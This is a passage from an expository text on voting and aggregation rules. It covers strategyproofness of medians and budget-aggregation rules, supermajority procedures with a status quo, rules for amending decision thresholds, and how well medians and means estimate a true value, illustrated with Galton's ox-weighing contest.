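Members can manipulate the geometric median, although each still pulls on the outcome with a force of 1. If everyone is honest, the workshop is 7.4 kilometres from the freelancer at (20, 10). If the freelancer proposes about (17.9, 10) instead, the direction of their pull changes and the workshop moves to within 7.1 kilometres of them. On a line, a member can only pull up or down, and an honest proposal always pulls in the right direction. In a plane, the outcome may move more easily in one direction than another, so pulling straight towards one's preferred location isn't always best.

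El-Mhamdi and colleagues, whose description of these unit forces appeared earlier, found that no fixed limit on the gain holds for all groups. In large groups the limit depends on how the members are spread out. Suppose a small push moves the outcome Λ times as far in its loosest direction as in its stiffest. A member's distance from the outcome under honesty is then at most about

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ)

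times the smallest distance they could achieve by misreporting. If members are spread evenly in all directions, Λ is 1 and the gain vanishes. If Λ is 4 the limit is 1.25, and if Λ is 9 it is 1.67. So the rule is most exposed when opinions on the different items are strongly correlated and the proposals lie close to one line. That is common in politics, which weakens any argument that large groups can ignore the problem.

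### A budget whose medians do not add up

Suppose three members of the cooperative, A, B and C, divide its budget between rent, equipment and training. The example comes from Freeman and colleagues, and the figures are percentages:

| | Rent | Equipment | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| Median | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The medians add up to 110 percent, so the group has to cut something. Most authors assume that members judge a budget by its L₁ distance from their own proposal, which is the sum of the differences on all items. A euro spent on the wrong item counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus. Four repairs give these results:

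| Rule | Rent | Equipment | Training | Total L₁ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised medians | 45.5 | 45.5 | 9.1 | 200 |
| Smallest total distance | 45 | 45 | 10 | 200 |
| Independent markets | 40 | 40 | 20 | 220 |
| Mean | 46.7 | 33.3 | 20 | 220 |

Normalising is simple, and Puppe and Rollmann tested it in the laboratory, but it rewards some misreporting. C wants 10 percent for training and gets 9.1. If C instead proposes 88.9 for rent and 11.1 for training, the medians become 50, 50 and 11.1, which normalise to 45, 45 and 10. The distance between the outcome and C's true preference falls from 90.9 to 90.

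Minimising the total distance is strategyproof if the group breaks ties suitably. Ties are common. For example, a budget of 50, 50 and 0 would also have a total distance of 200. Freeman and colleagues choose the most even of the tied budgets. The rule shares the median's drawbacks. The most popular item can take everything, and a single swing voter can decide where the whole budget goes.

### Moving phantoms

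Freeman and colleagues found a way to use generalised medians without exceeding the budget. As in Moulin's rule, they add n + 1 phantoms to the n proposals for each item, but these phantoms move. They all start at zero and rise continuously in a pattern the group chooses in advance, which is the same for every item. At each moment, the rule takes the median of the proposals and phantoms for each item. These medians rise with the phantoms, and the rule stops when they add up to the whole budget.

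Members can't gain by misreporting to influence when the phantoms stop. The proof separates a misreport into two effects. If the phantoms stayed where they were, the false proposal could only leave an item's median unchanged or move it away from the member's true value, just as with one number. Say these movements add up to D, which increases the member's L₁ distance by D. The phantoms then rise or fall to restore the correct total, which may bring some items closer to the member's values. But the total was wrong by at most D, and all the corrections go in the same direction, so they can reduce the distance by at most D. The misreport therefore never leaves the member with a smaller L₁ distance.

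This does not contradict Dietrich and List, because their definition of manipulation considers each item separately. Under independent markets, which is a moving-phantom rule, A could raise training from 20 to 25 percent, closer to the 50 percent A wants, by proposing to spend everything on it. But rent would rise from 40 to 50 and equipment would fall from 40 to 25, so A's total distance would grow from 80 to 100. The rule is therefore strategyproof only if members judge a budget by its total distance from the one they want, since a member who cares mainly about training would have a reason to lie.

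Different ways of moving the phantoms give different rules. If the phantoms go from 0 to 100 percent one after another, the result is the most even of the budgets with the smallest total distance. In the example, the first phantom reaches 100 while all the medians are still zero. When the second reaches 45, the medians are 45, 45 and 10, and the rule stops because they add up to 100.

### Independent markets, step by step

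In the independent markets rule, the phantoms are equally spaced throughout. With three members they are at 0, t, 2t and 3t, and t rises from zero until the medians add up to 100:

| t | Phantoms | Rent | Equipment | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 15 | 0, 15, 30, 45 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 75 |
| 20 | 0, 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

For example, at t = 20 the seven numbers for rent are 0, 0, 20, 40, 50, 60 and 90, so the median is 40. When the budget has only two items, the phantoms stop when they are evenly spaced over the whole scale, so the rule is the uniform-phantom median.

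The name comes from an equivalent description. Each item has its own market, and every market sells the same quantity of an imaginary good. Every member has one token for each market and spends it if the price is below the share they propose for that item. Suppose each market has five units for sale. In the rent market, B and C both value the good at more than 0.40, so at that price each buys 2.5 units with their token, and all five are sold. In the equipment market, A and B do the same. In the training market, only A is willing to pay 0.20, and one token buys all five units. The prices 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 add up to 1, so they are the budget. With any other quantity for sale, the prices would not add up to 1.

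The tokens can also be treated as votes in a game where each member may put up to one token on each item and the budget is divided in proportion to the totals. Freeman and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of this game gives the independent markets budget. In the example, the totals are 2, 2 and 1. Similarly, when members exaggerate under the mean, the equilibrium outcome is the uniform-phantom median.

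The independent markets rule is proportional, and even a swing voter's influence shrinks towards zero as the group grows. But the rule can be inefficient. Suppose two members divide a budget between rent and two other items, one proposing 80, 20 and 0 percent and the other 80, 0 and 20. The rule gives 60, 20 and 20, although both members would prefer 80, 10 and 10. In early simulations, Freeman and colleagues also found that it tends to pull budgets towards an equal division.

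### Three requirements that conflict

Only some of that inefficiency is avoidable. Freeman and colleagues showed that when the number of items is at least the square of the number of members, the only Pareto-efficient moving-phantom rule is the one that minimises total distance, and that rule isn't proportional. Brandt and colleagues showed that with at least three members and three items, no rule, whether or not it uses moving phantoms, is strategyproof, efficient and proportional when members judge budgets by L₁ distance.

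Their proof uses a few specific groups. In the first, one member wants half the budget for rent and half for equipment, a second wants everything for equipment, and a third wants everything for training. The three requirements allow only one outcome, which is 16.7 percent for rent, 50 percent for equipment and 33.3 percent for training.

To see why, suppose the first member claimed to want only rent. Proportionality would give each item a third, which is 66.7 points from the member's true preference. Reporting honestly must give the member a result at least that close, so rent gets at least 16.7. Equipment must then get at least 50, because otherwise moving a little money from rent to equipment would help the second member and hurt nobody.

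A variation on the group shows that neither item can get more than these minimums. If the first member wanted 25 percent for rent and 75 for equipment, similar reasoning would fix the outcome at 0, 66.7 and 33.3, again 66.7 points from what the member wants. If the half-and-half outcome gave rent more than 16.7 or equipment more than 50, this member could get a closer outcome by pretending to want half and half.

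Suppose the first member wants only rent, the second only equipment, and the third half for equipment and half for training. By symmetry, the outcome must be 33.3 percent for rent, 50 for equipment and 16.7 for training. Now suppose the first member instead wants half for rent and half for equipment. By claiming to want only rent, they could still get the outcome above, which differs from their true proposal by a total of 33.3 points. For them to do as well by being honest, training must get at most 16.7 percent. The third member could likewise claim to want only training, and the outcome would be 16.7 percent for rent, 50 for equipment and 33.3 for training. For the third member to do as well by being honest, training must get at least 33.3 percent, so no budget satisfies both conditions.

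Brandt and colleagues prove the same result for members who care only about the largest difference on any item, and they conjecture that it holds for every L_p distance in between. With only two items or two members, an L₁ rule can meet all three requirements. With more than two of each, a rule can meet any two of the requirements but not all three, so the group has to choose which one to give up.

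### What proportionality costs

*Social Welfare in Budget Aggregation* (Cembrano, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much satisfaction a group loses by requiring a proportional budget. It counts a member's satisfaction as the share of the budget that goes where the member wanted it. Suppose 10 of 100 members want everything spent on the same project and the other 90 each want a different project. Giving everything to the shared project fully satisfies 10 members, for a total of 10. A proportional budget gives that project 10 percent and every other project 1 percent, for a total of 10 × 0.1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9, which is lower by a factor of about 5.3.

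No proportional rule can avoid such losses, but the best ones never do worse than a factor of

n/(2√n − 1) for n members, or (√m + 1)/2 for m items.

With three items, the second limit is 1.37. A new moving-phantom rule, UtilProp, meets both limits. Its phantoms rise one after another, as they do when the group minimises total distance, but each stops at its place in the uniform spacing. For three members, these places are 100, 66.7, 33.3 and 0. UtilProp gives A, B and C 45, 45 and 10 percent, which is also the budget with the smallest total distance. For the two members who both wanted 80 percent for rent, it gives 80, 10 and 10, avoiding the obvious mistake that independent markets makes.

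On every list of proposals, UtilProp gives at least as much total satisfaction as any other proportional moving-phantom rule. Some strategyproof rules outside the moving-phantom class treat all members equally and all items equally, but none of the known ones is proportional. UtilProp is therefore a better default than independent markets for a group that wants proportionality, honest proposals and high total satisfaction, since independent markets can lose a factor of total satisfaction that grows in proportion to the number of members.

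The result depends on measuring satisfaction rather than distance. Suppose nine members want 100 percent of the budget to go to rent, and a tenth wants 95 percent for rent and 5 percent for equipment. Every strategyproof and proportional rule chooses the tenth member's budget. The total distance is then 90 points, whereas spending everything on rent would make it 10. The ratio of distances can therefore be large even when the members nearly agree, since here it is nine with only a twentieth of the budget at stake.

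Because proportionality is a weak requirement, Cembrano and colleagues also study a stronger one, decomposability, which gives each member an equal part of the budget and requires that this part go only to items whose final share is no larger than the member proposed. Requiring decomposability does not raise the worst-case loss, but no decomposable rule that treats all items alike is strategyproof. Suppose one member proposes 50, 50 and 0 percent for three items, and another proposes a third for each. Every such rule must choose equal thirds. If the first member instead proposes 41.7, 29.2 and 29.2 percent, the rule must choose that division, and the part of the budget spent as this member actually wants rises from 66.7 to 70.8 percent.

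### Budgets in whole units

Some budgets consist of whole units, such as staff positions or hours in a timetable. *Discrete Budget Aggregation* (Schmidt-Kraepelin, Suksompong and Utke, 2025) shows that calculating a fractional budget and rounding it, the natural solution, can destroy strategyproofness. The independent markets rule stops being strategyproof under several standard rounding methods, including Hamilton's, which rounds every share down and gives the remaining units to the items with the largest remainders. Minimising total distance and then applying Hamilton's method remains strategyproof if ties between items are broken in a fixed order.

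A more general solution is to move the phantoms in whole units, so that the result needs no rounding. Each item has its own set of phantoms, and only one phantom moves at a time, by one unit. The sum of the medians then rises by at most one unit per step, so it cannot jump past the budget. Every rule of this kind is strategyproof when members propose whole units. However, the order in which the phantoms move favours some items. This is unavoidable, because if two members want a single position for two different departments, only one department can get it.

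Poorly chosen phantoms can also give units to an item that nobody wanted. In an example that Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues use to illustrate the method, two members divide four units among three items and propose 4, 0, 0 and 3, 1, 0. The outcome is 2, 1, 1, so the third item receives a unit.

Some of these rules are proportional up to rounding when each member wants to fund only one item. A computer-aided proof showed that no strategyproof rule can give stronger guarantees to groups of like-minded members.

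If members may propose fractions but the outcome must be in whole units, then with three or more items, every strategyproof rule that can produce all possible budgets is a dictatorship. To see why, suppose there is only one unit to allocate. A member who proposes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 likes the first item best and the third least, and other fractions produce every other ranking. The group is choosing one winner from arbitrary rankings, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. A committee filling whole positions should therefore ask for whole numbers.

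### When members care about ratios

L₁ distance is a questionable measure of how people judge budgets. Suppose a member wants three countries to get 10, 40 and 50 percent of the time at a conference. An outcome of 0, 45 and 55 is only 20 points away, yet it silences one country completely. Brandt and colleagues propose Leontief utilities for such cases. A member divides each item's actual share by the share they proposed, ignoring items for which they proposed nothing, and judges the budget by the smallest of these ratios. The conference outcome then has a utility of zero. In symbols, if member i proposes the share pᵢⱼ for item j and the outcome is qⱼ, the utility is

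uᵢ(q) = min over all j with pᵢⱼ > 0 of qⱼ/pᵢⱼ.

The three-way conflict disappears under these preferences. The Nash product rule, which chooses the budget that maximises the product of all members' utilities, is efficient, proportional and strategyproof, even against groups of members who coordinate. Brandt and colleagues prove that it is the only continuous rule that resists such groups and also guarantees every group a fair return on its part of the budget. Under this guarantee, no group could make all its members better off by spending its proportional part separately, however badly the others spent the rest.

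For A, B and C, the Nash product rule gives each item a third of the budget. A and B each get two thirds of what they wanted on their worst-funded item, and C gets 37 percent. With a split of 45, 45 and 10, A would get only 20 percent, because training would receive 10 percent of the budget instead of the 50 percent A wanted. The rule funds every item for which anyone proposed money. This suits a budget where each item has to function, but it also lets a member who proposes 1 percent for a marginal project keep it funded.

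For the two members who both wanted 80 percent for rent, the answer depends heavily on the assumed preferences. The Nash product rule gives them 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7 percent, so each gets five sixths of what they wanted on every item they care about. Under L₁ distance, both would prefer 80, 10 and 10. Under Leontief utilities, that budget would be worse for both, because each would get only half of what they wanted for their second item.

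Each rule is also strategyproof only for the preferences it assumes. If the first of these members cares about L₁ distance, they can propose 76.2, 23.8 and 0 under the Nash product rule. The outcome becomes 64, 20 and 16, and their distance from the outcome falls from 33.3 to 32. If they have Leontief utilities and the group uses independent markets, they can propose 82, 18 and 0 and raise their utility from 0.75 to 0.775. With one number, the median is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, so the group does not need to know anything else about its members' preferences. With three or more items, the group has to judge how its members compare budgets to tell whether a rule is strategyproof for them, and their proposals do not contain that information.

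## How do the rules work with a status quo and a supermajority requirement?

So far, the outcome has depended only on what the members propose. Many groups also give weight to the status quo, and some require more than a simple majority to change it. Shapiro and Talmon include both in a procedure that a community could use to decide its fees, budgets, boards, bylaws and decision rules.

### From sealed votes to a decision

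Each member submits their ideal outcome as a sealed vote, which also counts as a proposal. The group then opens the votes, and nobody can change theirs until the decision is over. If member i votes for vᵢ and the status quo is s, the member's gain from a proposal p is

d(vᵢ, s) − d(vᵢ, p),

where d is distance. A proposal has support if at least k of the n members have a positive gain. Here k is the required share of the membership, rounded up, so a group of five needs three supporters for a simple majority and four for two thirds.

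Each supported proposal gets a score. Under the supermajority order statistic (the authors' "generalised median"), the score is the k-th largest gain, which is the gain of the least enthusiastic supporter the proposal needs. Under their "mean", the score is the average gain of all members. The proposal with the highest positive score wins, and if no score is positive, the status quo stays.

In later rounds, each member may make one public proposal at a time. It can come from any source, such as negotiation, an optimisation program or an AI mediator. The proposer must prefer it to the status quo, it must have support, and it must beat the best score of the previous round. It must also lie at least a fixed distance from every vote and every earlier public proposal, so the rounds cannot go on forever. The procedure ends when the same proposal wins twice in a row, or when two rounds pass without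 a supported proposal.

The five freelancers, whose current commission is 30 percent, have these gains:

| Proposed commission (percent) | 10 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of the member at 10 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| Gain of the member at 12 | 16 | 18 | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| Gain of the member at 14 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| Gain of the member at 24 | −8 | −6 | −4 | 6 | −10 |
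| Gain of the member at 40 | −20 | −18 | −16 | −6 | 10 |
| Third-largest gain | 12 | 14 | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| Fourth-largest gain | −8 | −6 | −4 | 6 | −10 |
| Average gain | 4 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 | −6 |

With a simple majority, a commission of 14 percent has the highest score. With a two-thirds requirement, 24 percent is the only rate with the four supporters it needs, so the commission falls to 24 percent.

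### Extra votes for the status quo

On a single scale, the order-statistic rule is one of Moulin's generalised medians. Members with lower votes gain at least as much from a proposal below the status quo as members with higher votes, so the k-th largest gain belongs to the member with the k-th lowest vote. That member gains most when the proposal equals their own vote, so the k-th lowest vote wins if it is below the status quo. By the same reasoning, the k-th highest vote wins if it is above the status quo. These cannot both happen when k is more than n/2, because the k lowest and k highest votes then have a member in common. If neither happens, the status quo remains.

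In every case, the outcome is the median of the n votes and

2k − n − 1 phantoms at the status quo.

The two-thirds requirement therefore adds two phantoms at 30. Together with the five members' values, this gives 10, 12, 14, 24, 30, 30 and 40, whose median is 24. If the cooperative required all five members to agree, there would be four phantoms and the commission would stay at 30. By Moulin's theorem, the rule is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, even though the scores use distances. Public proposals make no difference here, because no other value can match the winner's score.

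The outcome now depends on the starting point. If the current commission were 5 percent, the two-thirds rule would raise it to 12, and any commission from 12 to 24 would stay where it is. *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) notes that supermajority rules typically leave such an interval of unbeaten outcomes. It models a legislature in which the last and least enthusiastic supporter needed for a change has all the bargaining power, an assumption it traces to Black in 1948. The freelancer at 24 is that supporter and gets the commission they want.

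Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, also add votes for the status quo, but to protect online communities from fake accounts and low turnout. Suppose two fake members both propose a commission of 0. The ordinary median of the seven proposals would be 12, lower than the honest members' median of 14. Adding two votes for the status quo of 30 brings the median back to 14. But when there are no fake members, the two added votes mean that the commission falls only to 24 instead of 14. Meir and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety, the ability of honest members to keep the status quo, and liveness, their ability to change it.

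### An exception for groups of even size

Shapiro and Talmon state that on a single scale honest voting is always a best strategy, for every requirement from one half upwards. This is false when the requirement is exactly one half and the number of members is even, in which case their definition lets a proposal pass with only half the members in favour.

Suppose two people share an office. One wants the thermostat 1 degree lower and the other wants it 2 degrees higher. Since k is 1, both proposals have support, and their scores are 1 and 2. The second person wins, which leaves the first person 3 degrees from their ideal. If the first person instead asks for 2.1 degrees lower, their proposal scores 2.1 and wins, leaving them 1.1 degrees from their ideal.

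The proof assumes that one member's vote determines the outcome. This can fail when k = n/2, because the k-th lowest vote can be below the status quo while the k-th highest is above it, and the winner is then whichever of the two is further from the status quo. Shapiro and Talmon mention that votes may split evenly, and suggest a requirement slightly above one half for communities that want a strict majority. They present this as a matter of preference, but the higher requirement also makes the rule strategyproof. It adds one phantom at the status quo, the tie-breaking phantom from earlier.

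### Manipulation in two dimensions

When a group chooses a point on a map, members can gain by misreporting, as Shapiro and Talmon show with the positions in this example. Suppose three freelancers rent a workshop at (0, 0), measured in kilometres, and would rather be at (2.5, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, −1). At least two of them must support a move. If everyone votes honestly and nobody makes a public proposal, (1, 2) wins, which brings the workshop 0.89 kilometres closer to the first freelancer's preferred place. If the first freelancer votes for (5, −5) instead, (1, 2) loses the support it needs. The first freelancer can then publicly propose (2.5, 1), which wins and brings the workshop 2.69 kilometres closer. After an honest vote, a public proposal could bring it at most 2.24 kilometres closer.

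That example works only if nobody replies. Given the false vote, the third freelancer could propose a point near (−0.35, −1.43), which has a higher score than (2.5, 1). The first freelancer would then be worse off than if the workshop had never moved.

A smaller lie is safer. Suppose the members keep making public proposals until they find the location with the highest score. That location is 1.13 kilometres from the first freelancer's ideal if everyone is honest, but 0.97 kilometres away if that freelancer votes for (3.33, 0.45). Public proposals therefore do not remove the incentive to misreport.

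Shapiro and Talmon argue that when votes are sealed, members lack the information they need to lie well. They prove that with a simple majority, no misreport weakly dominates honesty, meaning that for every false vote, honesty would have been better for at least one combination of the other votes. Strategyproofness requires much more, that honesty is never worse however the others vote.

Even averaging the proposals passes this weaker test. If all the others want what you want, an honest proposal gives you exactly that, and any other proposal moves the mean away from it. Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, found that many familiar voting rules also pass when a voter knows nothing about the other votes. These include the Borda count, which awards points by rank, and every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner (an option that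 beats each of the others in a majority vote). If the voter knows all the other votes, the test becomes as strict as strategyproofness, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Members of a small cooperative often have a good idea of what the others want, especially after an earlier decision in which the group revealed everyone's votes.

Shapiro and Talmon could not prove the same result for their mean score and leave it as a conjecture. For an odd number of members, the construction in their proof is enough to prove it. If half of the other members want what the member wants and the other half want what the member would falsely vote for, the member's vote decides which of the two wins under either score.

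### When a new supporter makes a proposal lose

On a single scale, the order-statistic rule satisfies reinforcement monotonicity whenever k is more than n/2, because it is a generalised median. In other spaces, a proposal can lose because another member adopts it. Shapiro and Talmon give an example with seven members, where a proposal needs four supporters. Proposal w has exactly four, and the smallest gain among them is 0.01. Proposal p has only three. The member who gains 0.01 then changes their vote to w, which raises the fourth-largest gain from w to 0.02. But p is close to w, so this member also starts to support p. The fourth-largest gain from p becomes 0.1, and p wins.

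Shapiro and Talmon consider this the wrong test for their procedure, because members express support through public proposals and cannot change their votes. Making a public proposal leaves all other scores unchanged, so in that round a member cannot lose by proposing something they prefer to the current winner. This answers the objection within one decision, but it does not help a member who has come to support the winning proposal by the time the group next votes on the same question.

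### Repeated decisions can still cycle

Shapiro and Talmon prove that their rule cannot cycle among proposals, because it gives each one a numerical score by comparing it only with the status quo. But the winner becomes the status quo for the next decision.

Suppose three members rank three priorities as ABC, BCA and CAB, and measure distance by how many swaps of neighbouring items turn one ranking into another. The current ranking is ABC. A public proposal of CBA wins with the support of the second and third members, because it is one swap from each of their votes and ABC is two swaps from each. If the group decides again with the same votes, BCA can replace CBA, then ACB can replace BCA, and ABC can replace ACB. Some of these steps depend on how the group breaks ties, but for each of the six possible rankings there is another that two members prefer. If somebody always proposes such a ranking,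 the group will eventually return to one it has already rejected. A two-thirds requirement would not prevent this, because two of three members already meet it.

According to *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), a supermajority requirement has two purposes, to prevent such cycles and to protect the status quo from accidental majorities. The paper's rule lets an option replace the status quo only if the option also ranks above it in an ordering that cannot be circular. On a single scale, such cycles do not arise under the order-statistic rule with k above n/2. Once the freelancers have moved from 30 to 24, they stay there under the same votes.

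### The compromise gap

The best outcome may be one that nobody voted for. The compromise gap is the difference between the highest score any outcome could get and the highest score among the members' votes. On a single scale, the gap is zero for the order-statistic rule if k is more than n/2, because the winning vote has the highest possible score.

In the workshop example, the best vote, (1, 2), scores 0.89. The best location on the map, about (1.56, 1.63), scores 1.56, so the gap between the two scores is 0.67. Shapiro and Talmon prove that this gap is never larger than the distance from the best location to the nearest vote, which here is also 0.67.

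They also tested a simple way of finding compromises: take the midpoint of every pair of proposals and submit the one with the highest score. For the workshop, the midpoint of the first two votes scores 1.33 and closes two thirds of the gap. They ran simulations with 200 to 500 randomly generated sets of votes for each setting:

| Setting | Members | Groups with a gap (percent) | Average share of the gap closed (percent) |
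|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a plane | 5 | 99 | 41 |
| Points in a plane | 21 | 100 | 79 |
| Points in a plane | 51 | 96 | 96 |
| Budgets with four items | 5 | 97 | 52 |
| Budgets with four items | 21 | 99 | 81 |
| Committees from eight candidates | 5 | 69 | 97 |
| Committees from eight candidates | 21 | 36 | 100 |
| Rankings of five items | 5 | 63 | 82 |
| Rankings of five items | 21 | 32 | 99 |

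The method does worst for small groups choosing a location or a budget, because they have few pairs to combine. A cooperative of five would therefore benefit most from a better source of compromises. The simulated votes were spread uniformly over the possible outcomes, so the figures may not apply to groups that split into camps.

### Rankings, committees and texts

Restricting the choice to submitted proposals makes the outcome easier to compute. Without this restriction, an L_p rule has to search all possible outcomes, and ten priorities already have more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Bulteau and colleagues show that finding the best ranking is NP-hard for every p, which means that no known method does it quickly in all large cases.

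For p = 1, the L_p outcome is the Kemeny ranking, which takes the fewest total swaps to reach from the members' rankings. Finding it was already known to be NP-hard. Bulteau and colleagues extend this result to larger p by building a longer problem from three copies of the original, arranged so that all three voters are equally far from the best outcome. Raising the distances to the power p then doesn't change which outcome is best, so anyone who could solve the longer problem could also find the Kemeny ranking.

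Choosing a committee of any size is computationally easy for p = 1, because the group includes every candidate whom a majority of members include. It is NP-hard for larger p. Bulteau and colleagues list the problem for legal texts as NP-hard for p = 1 and p = ∞.

Under Shapiro and Talmon's rule, a group of n members has at most 2n proposals to score in any round. Five members ranking ten priorities would need at most 50 distances, each of which a computer can calculate almost instantly. The group avoids the hard problem of finding the best possible ranking, but the best submitted ranking may be far from it. If a member's software finds a good approximation, the group can score it like any other proposal.

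For texts, the choice of distance is a bigger problem than the computation. Counting edits puts a clause very close to its negation and can put two clauses with the same meaning far apart. Shapiro and Talmon acknowledge this and suggest measuring differences in meaning instead, possibly with language models.

### Which score should a community use?

Shapiro and Talmon recommend that communities that want every decision to have broad support use the k-th largest gain rather than the average gain. They wanted a rule suitable for economic models of cooperatives, which need an objective for the cooperative to maximise. With a simple majority and an odd number of members, the k-th largest gain is the median gain, which can serve as that objective.

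When an odd-sized group chooses one number by simple majority, the mean gain and the k-th largest gain both select the median proposal, but they differ under a two-thirds requirement. The freelancer at 24 supports any commission between 18 and 30, and the mean gain rises as the commission falls towards 18. A public proposal of 18.1 therefore has a mean gain of 4.8 and beats 24, which has 3.6. The freelancer can prevent this by voting for 27, because a proposal then has to be above 24 to get a fourth supporter. The mean is therefore open to manipulation even on a single scale, which is a good reason to prefer the k-th largest gain when a group requires a supermajority.

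The authors mistakenly argue that, under the mean, a minority with a strong preference for the status quo could defeat a value that a majority proposes if there were no support requirement. If a majority proposes w, any other value is worse for each of them by its full distance from w, and by the triangle inequality no other member can gain more than that distance, so w always has the highest average gain. Bulteau and colleagues had already shown this for L₁, which is the same rule.

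### Changing the requirement itself

A supermajority requirement gives little protection if a simple majority can abolish it. Suppose the cooperative requires four supporters for a new commission but only three to change that requirement. The freelancers at 10, 12 and 14 could lower it to three and then set the commission at 14 instead of 24. Talmon and Shapiro (2021) warn that three fifths of the voters could likewise lower a two-thirds requirement to get their way. Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon (2021), in *How to Amend a Constitution?*, give the example of the "nuclear option" in the US Senate, where a simple majority removed the need for 60 votes to end debate on nominations.

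The h-rule prevents this. Each member states the requirement they prefer, and the group then applies three steps:

1. It raises the requirement to the highest level x for which at least a share x of the members want x or more.
2. If it cannot raise it, it lowers it to the lowest level x for which enough members to meet the current requirement want x or less.
3. If neither is possible, the requirement stays the same.

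Suppose the cooperative requires three supporters for a change, and its members would like to require 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Four of them want at least four, so the requirement rises to four. Lowering it again would take four votes, and only one member wants that. If the members instead care only about this year's commission, the three with the lowest peaks want a requirement of three, the member at 24 wants four and the member at 40 wants five. Only two members would then vote to raise the requirement from three to four, which takes three votes, and only three would vote to lower it from four to three, which takes four. The cooperative therefore keeps whichever of the two requirements it started with.

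Because of rounding, a change to the supermajority requirement can have no effect. In Shapiro and Talmon's example, five members raise the requirement from one half to three fifths, but both thresholds require three supporters.

The rule comes from *In the Beginning there were n Agents* (Abramowitz, Shapiro and Talmon, 2020). Its main condition is that a change must pass under both the old requirement and the new one. Shapiro and Talmon say that this condition and a few basic axioms determine the rule uniquely, but the 2020 proof also needs the group to choose the level that most members prefer among those that pass. If the group must instead choose the passing level closest to the current one, the same axioms lead to a different, more cautious rule. A group that starts from a simple majority and applies the cautious rule repeatedly ends up at the same level as under the original rule.

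The name refers to the h-index, the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Here h is the largest share x for which at least a share x of the members want a requirement of x or more. *How to Amend a Constitution?* also considers the rule that always chooses h, whatever the current requirement, and points out that this rule is strategyproof because it is a generalised median. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is the uniform-phantom median.

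## Which rule comes closest to the truth when there is a right answer?

If the five freelancers' answers of 10, 12, 14, 24 and 40 percent are estimates of the commission that would cover next year's costs, the best rule depends on the kinds of mistakes members make.

### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, discarded 13 that were defective or illegible, and analysed the other 787. He reported a median of 1,207 pounds and a true weight of 1,198, so the median was 9 pounds, or 0.8 percent, too high.

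These figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found from Galton's worksheets that the median was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197, so the error was 11 pounds. Galton's handwritten draft had the right median and error but the wrong weight. He seems to have noticed that the numbers didn't add up and changed a correct one instead of the weight.

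The mean did better than the median. A reader named Hooker estimated from the published percentiles that the mean was about 1,196, and Galton (1907), in *Ballot Box*, replied that it was 1,197, which exactly matches the corrected weight. Wallis points out that trimming would only have added error, because it moves the estimate from the mean towards the median.

The mean's lack of error was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of 61.9 pounds, so even if the crowd had no overall bias, the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically miss by about 2 pounds. Chance is a less likely explanation for the median's error. 434 competitors guessed too high and 352 too low. If errors in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one contest in 200.

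The mean avoided this bias because the low guesses were further off than the high ones. A quarter of the guesses were more than 45 pounds below the published median, while the top quarter began only 29 pounds above it. (Galton swapped these two figures in his text, but his table has them right.) He called the asymmetry a "curious anomaly" and did not claim to know its cause. The high and low errors might not cancel out as closely in another crowd.

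### Why the best p depends on the errors

Let θ be the true value and let each answer be θ plus an error e. Suppose the errors are independent and their probability density is proportional to exp(−|e/s|^p), where s sets their typical size. The density of the whole list of answers is then proportional to

exp(−(|v₁ − θ|^p + … + |vₙ − θ|^p)/s^p).

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ that makes this as large as possible. That value minimises the sum in the exponent, so it is the L_p outcome. *Estimation from Quantized Gaussian Measurements* (2018) lists the familiar cases. For Laplace errors (p = 1), which have long tails, the estimate is the median. For normal errors (p = 2), it is the mean. For uniform errors (p = ∞), which are equally likely up to a fixed limit, it is the mid-range.

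The answer of 40 percent shows why the error distribution matters. Suppose errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. If they are normal, an answer of 40 is four times as likely when the true commission is 20 as when it is 14. If they are Laplace, it is only 2.3 times as likely. If the answer were 90, the ratio would be 80 for normal errors but still 2.3 for Laplace errors. If errors are uniform and never exceed 20 points, the answer of 40 rules out everything below 20, and the answer of 10 rules out everything above 30. All values from 20 to 30 fit equally well, and the mid-range, 25, is their midpoint.

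### How much accuracy the wrong rule loses

Statisticians usually compare estimators by their variance, which for errors centred on zero is the average squared distance from the truth. With normal errors of variance σ², the mean of n answers has variance σ²/n and the median has variance of about πσ²/(2n) in large samples, according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026). The median's variance is therefore about 1.57 times the mean's, so a group needs about 157 members for its median to be as accurate as the mean of 100. With Laplace errors, the median's variance in large samples is half the mean's, according to *The Variance-Gamma Process for Option Pricing* (2025).

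For uniform errors on an interval of length 1, the exact variances are

- 1/(2(n + 1)(n + 2)) for the mid-range,
- 1/(12n) for the mean, and
- 1/(4(n + 2)) for the median, if n is odd.

When 25 members' answers are drawn uniformly from an interval of length 1 centred on the truth, the mean squared errors of the mid-range, mean and median are 0.0007, 0.0033 and 0.0093. The mid-range has the smallest error because the lowest and highest answers lie very close to the ends of the interval. For this reason, *Attainability of Two-Point Testing Rates for Finite-Sample Location Estimation* (2025) explains, its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the errors of the mean and median shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

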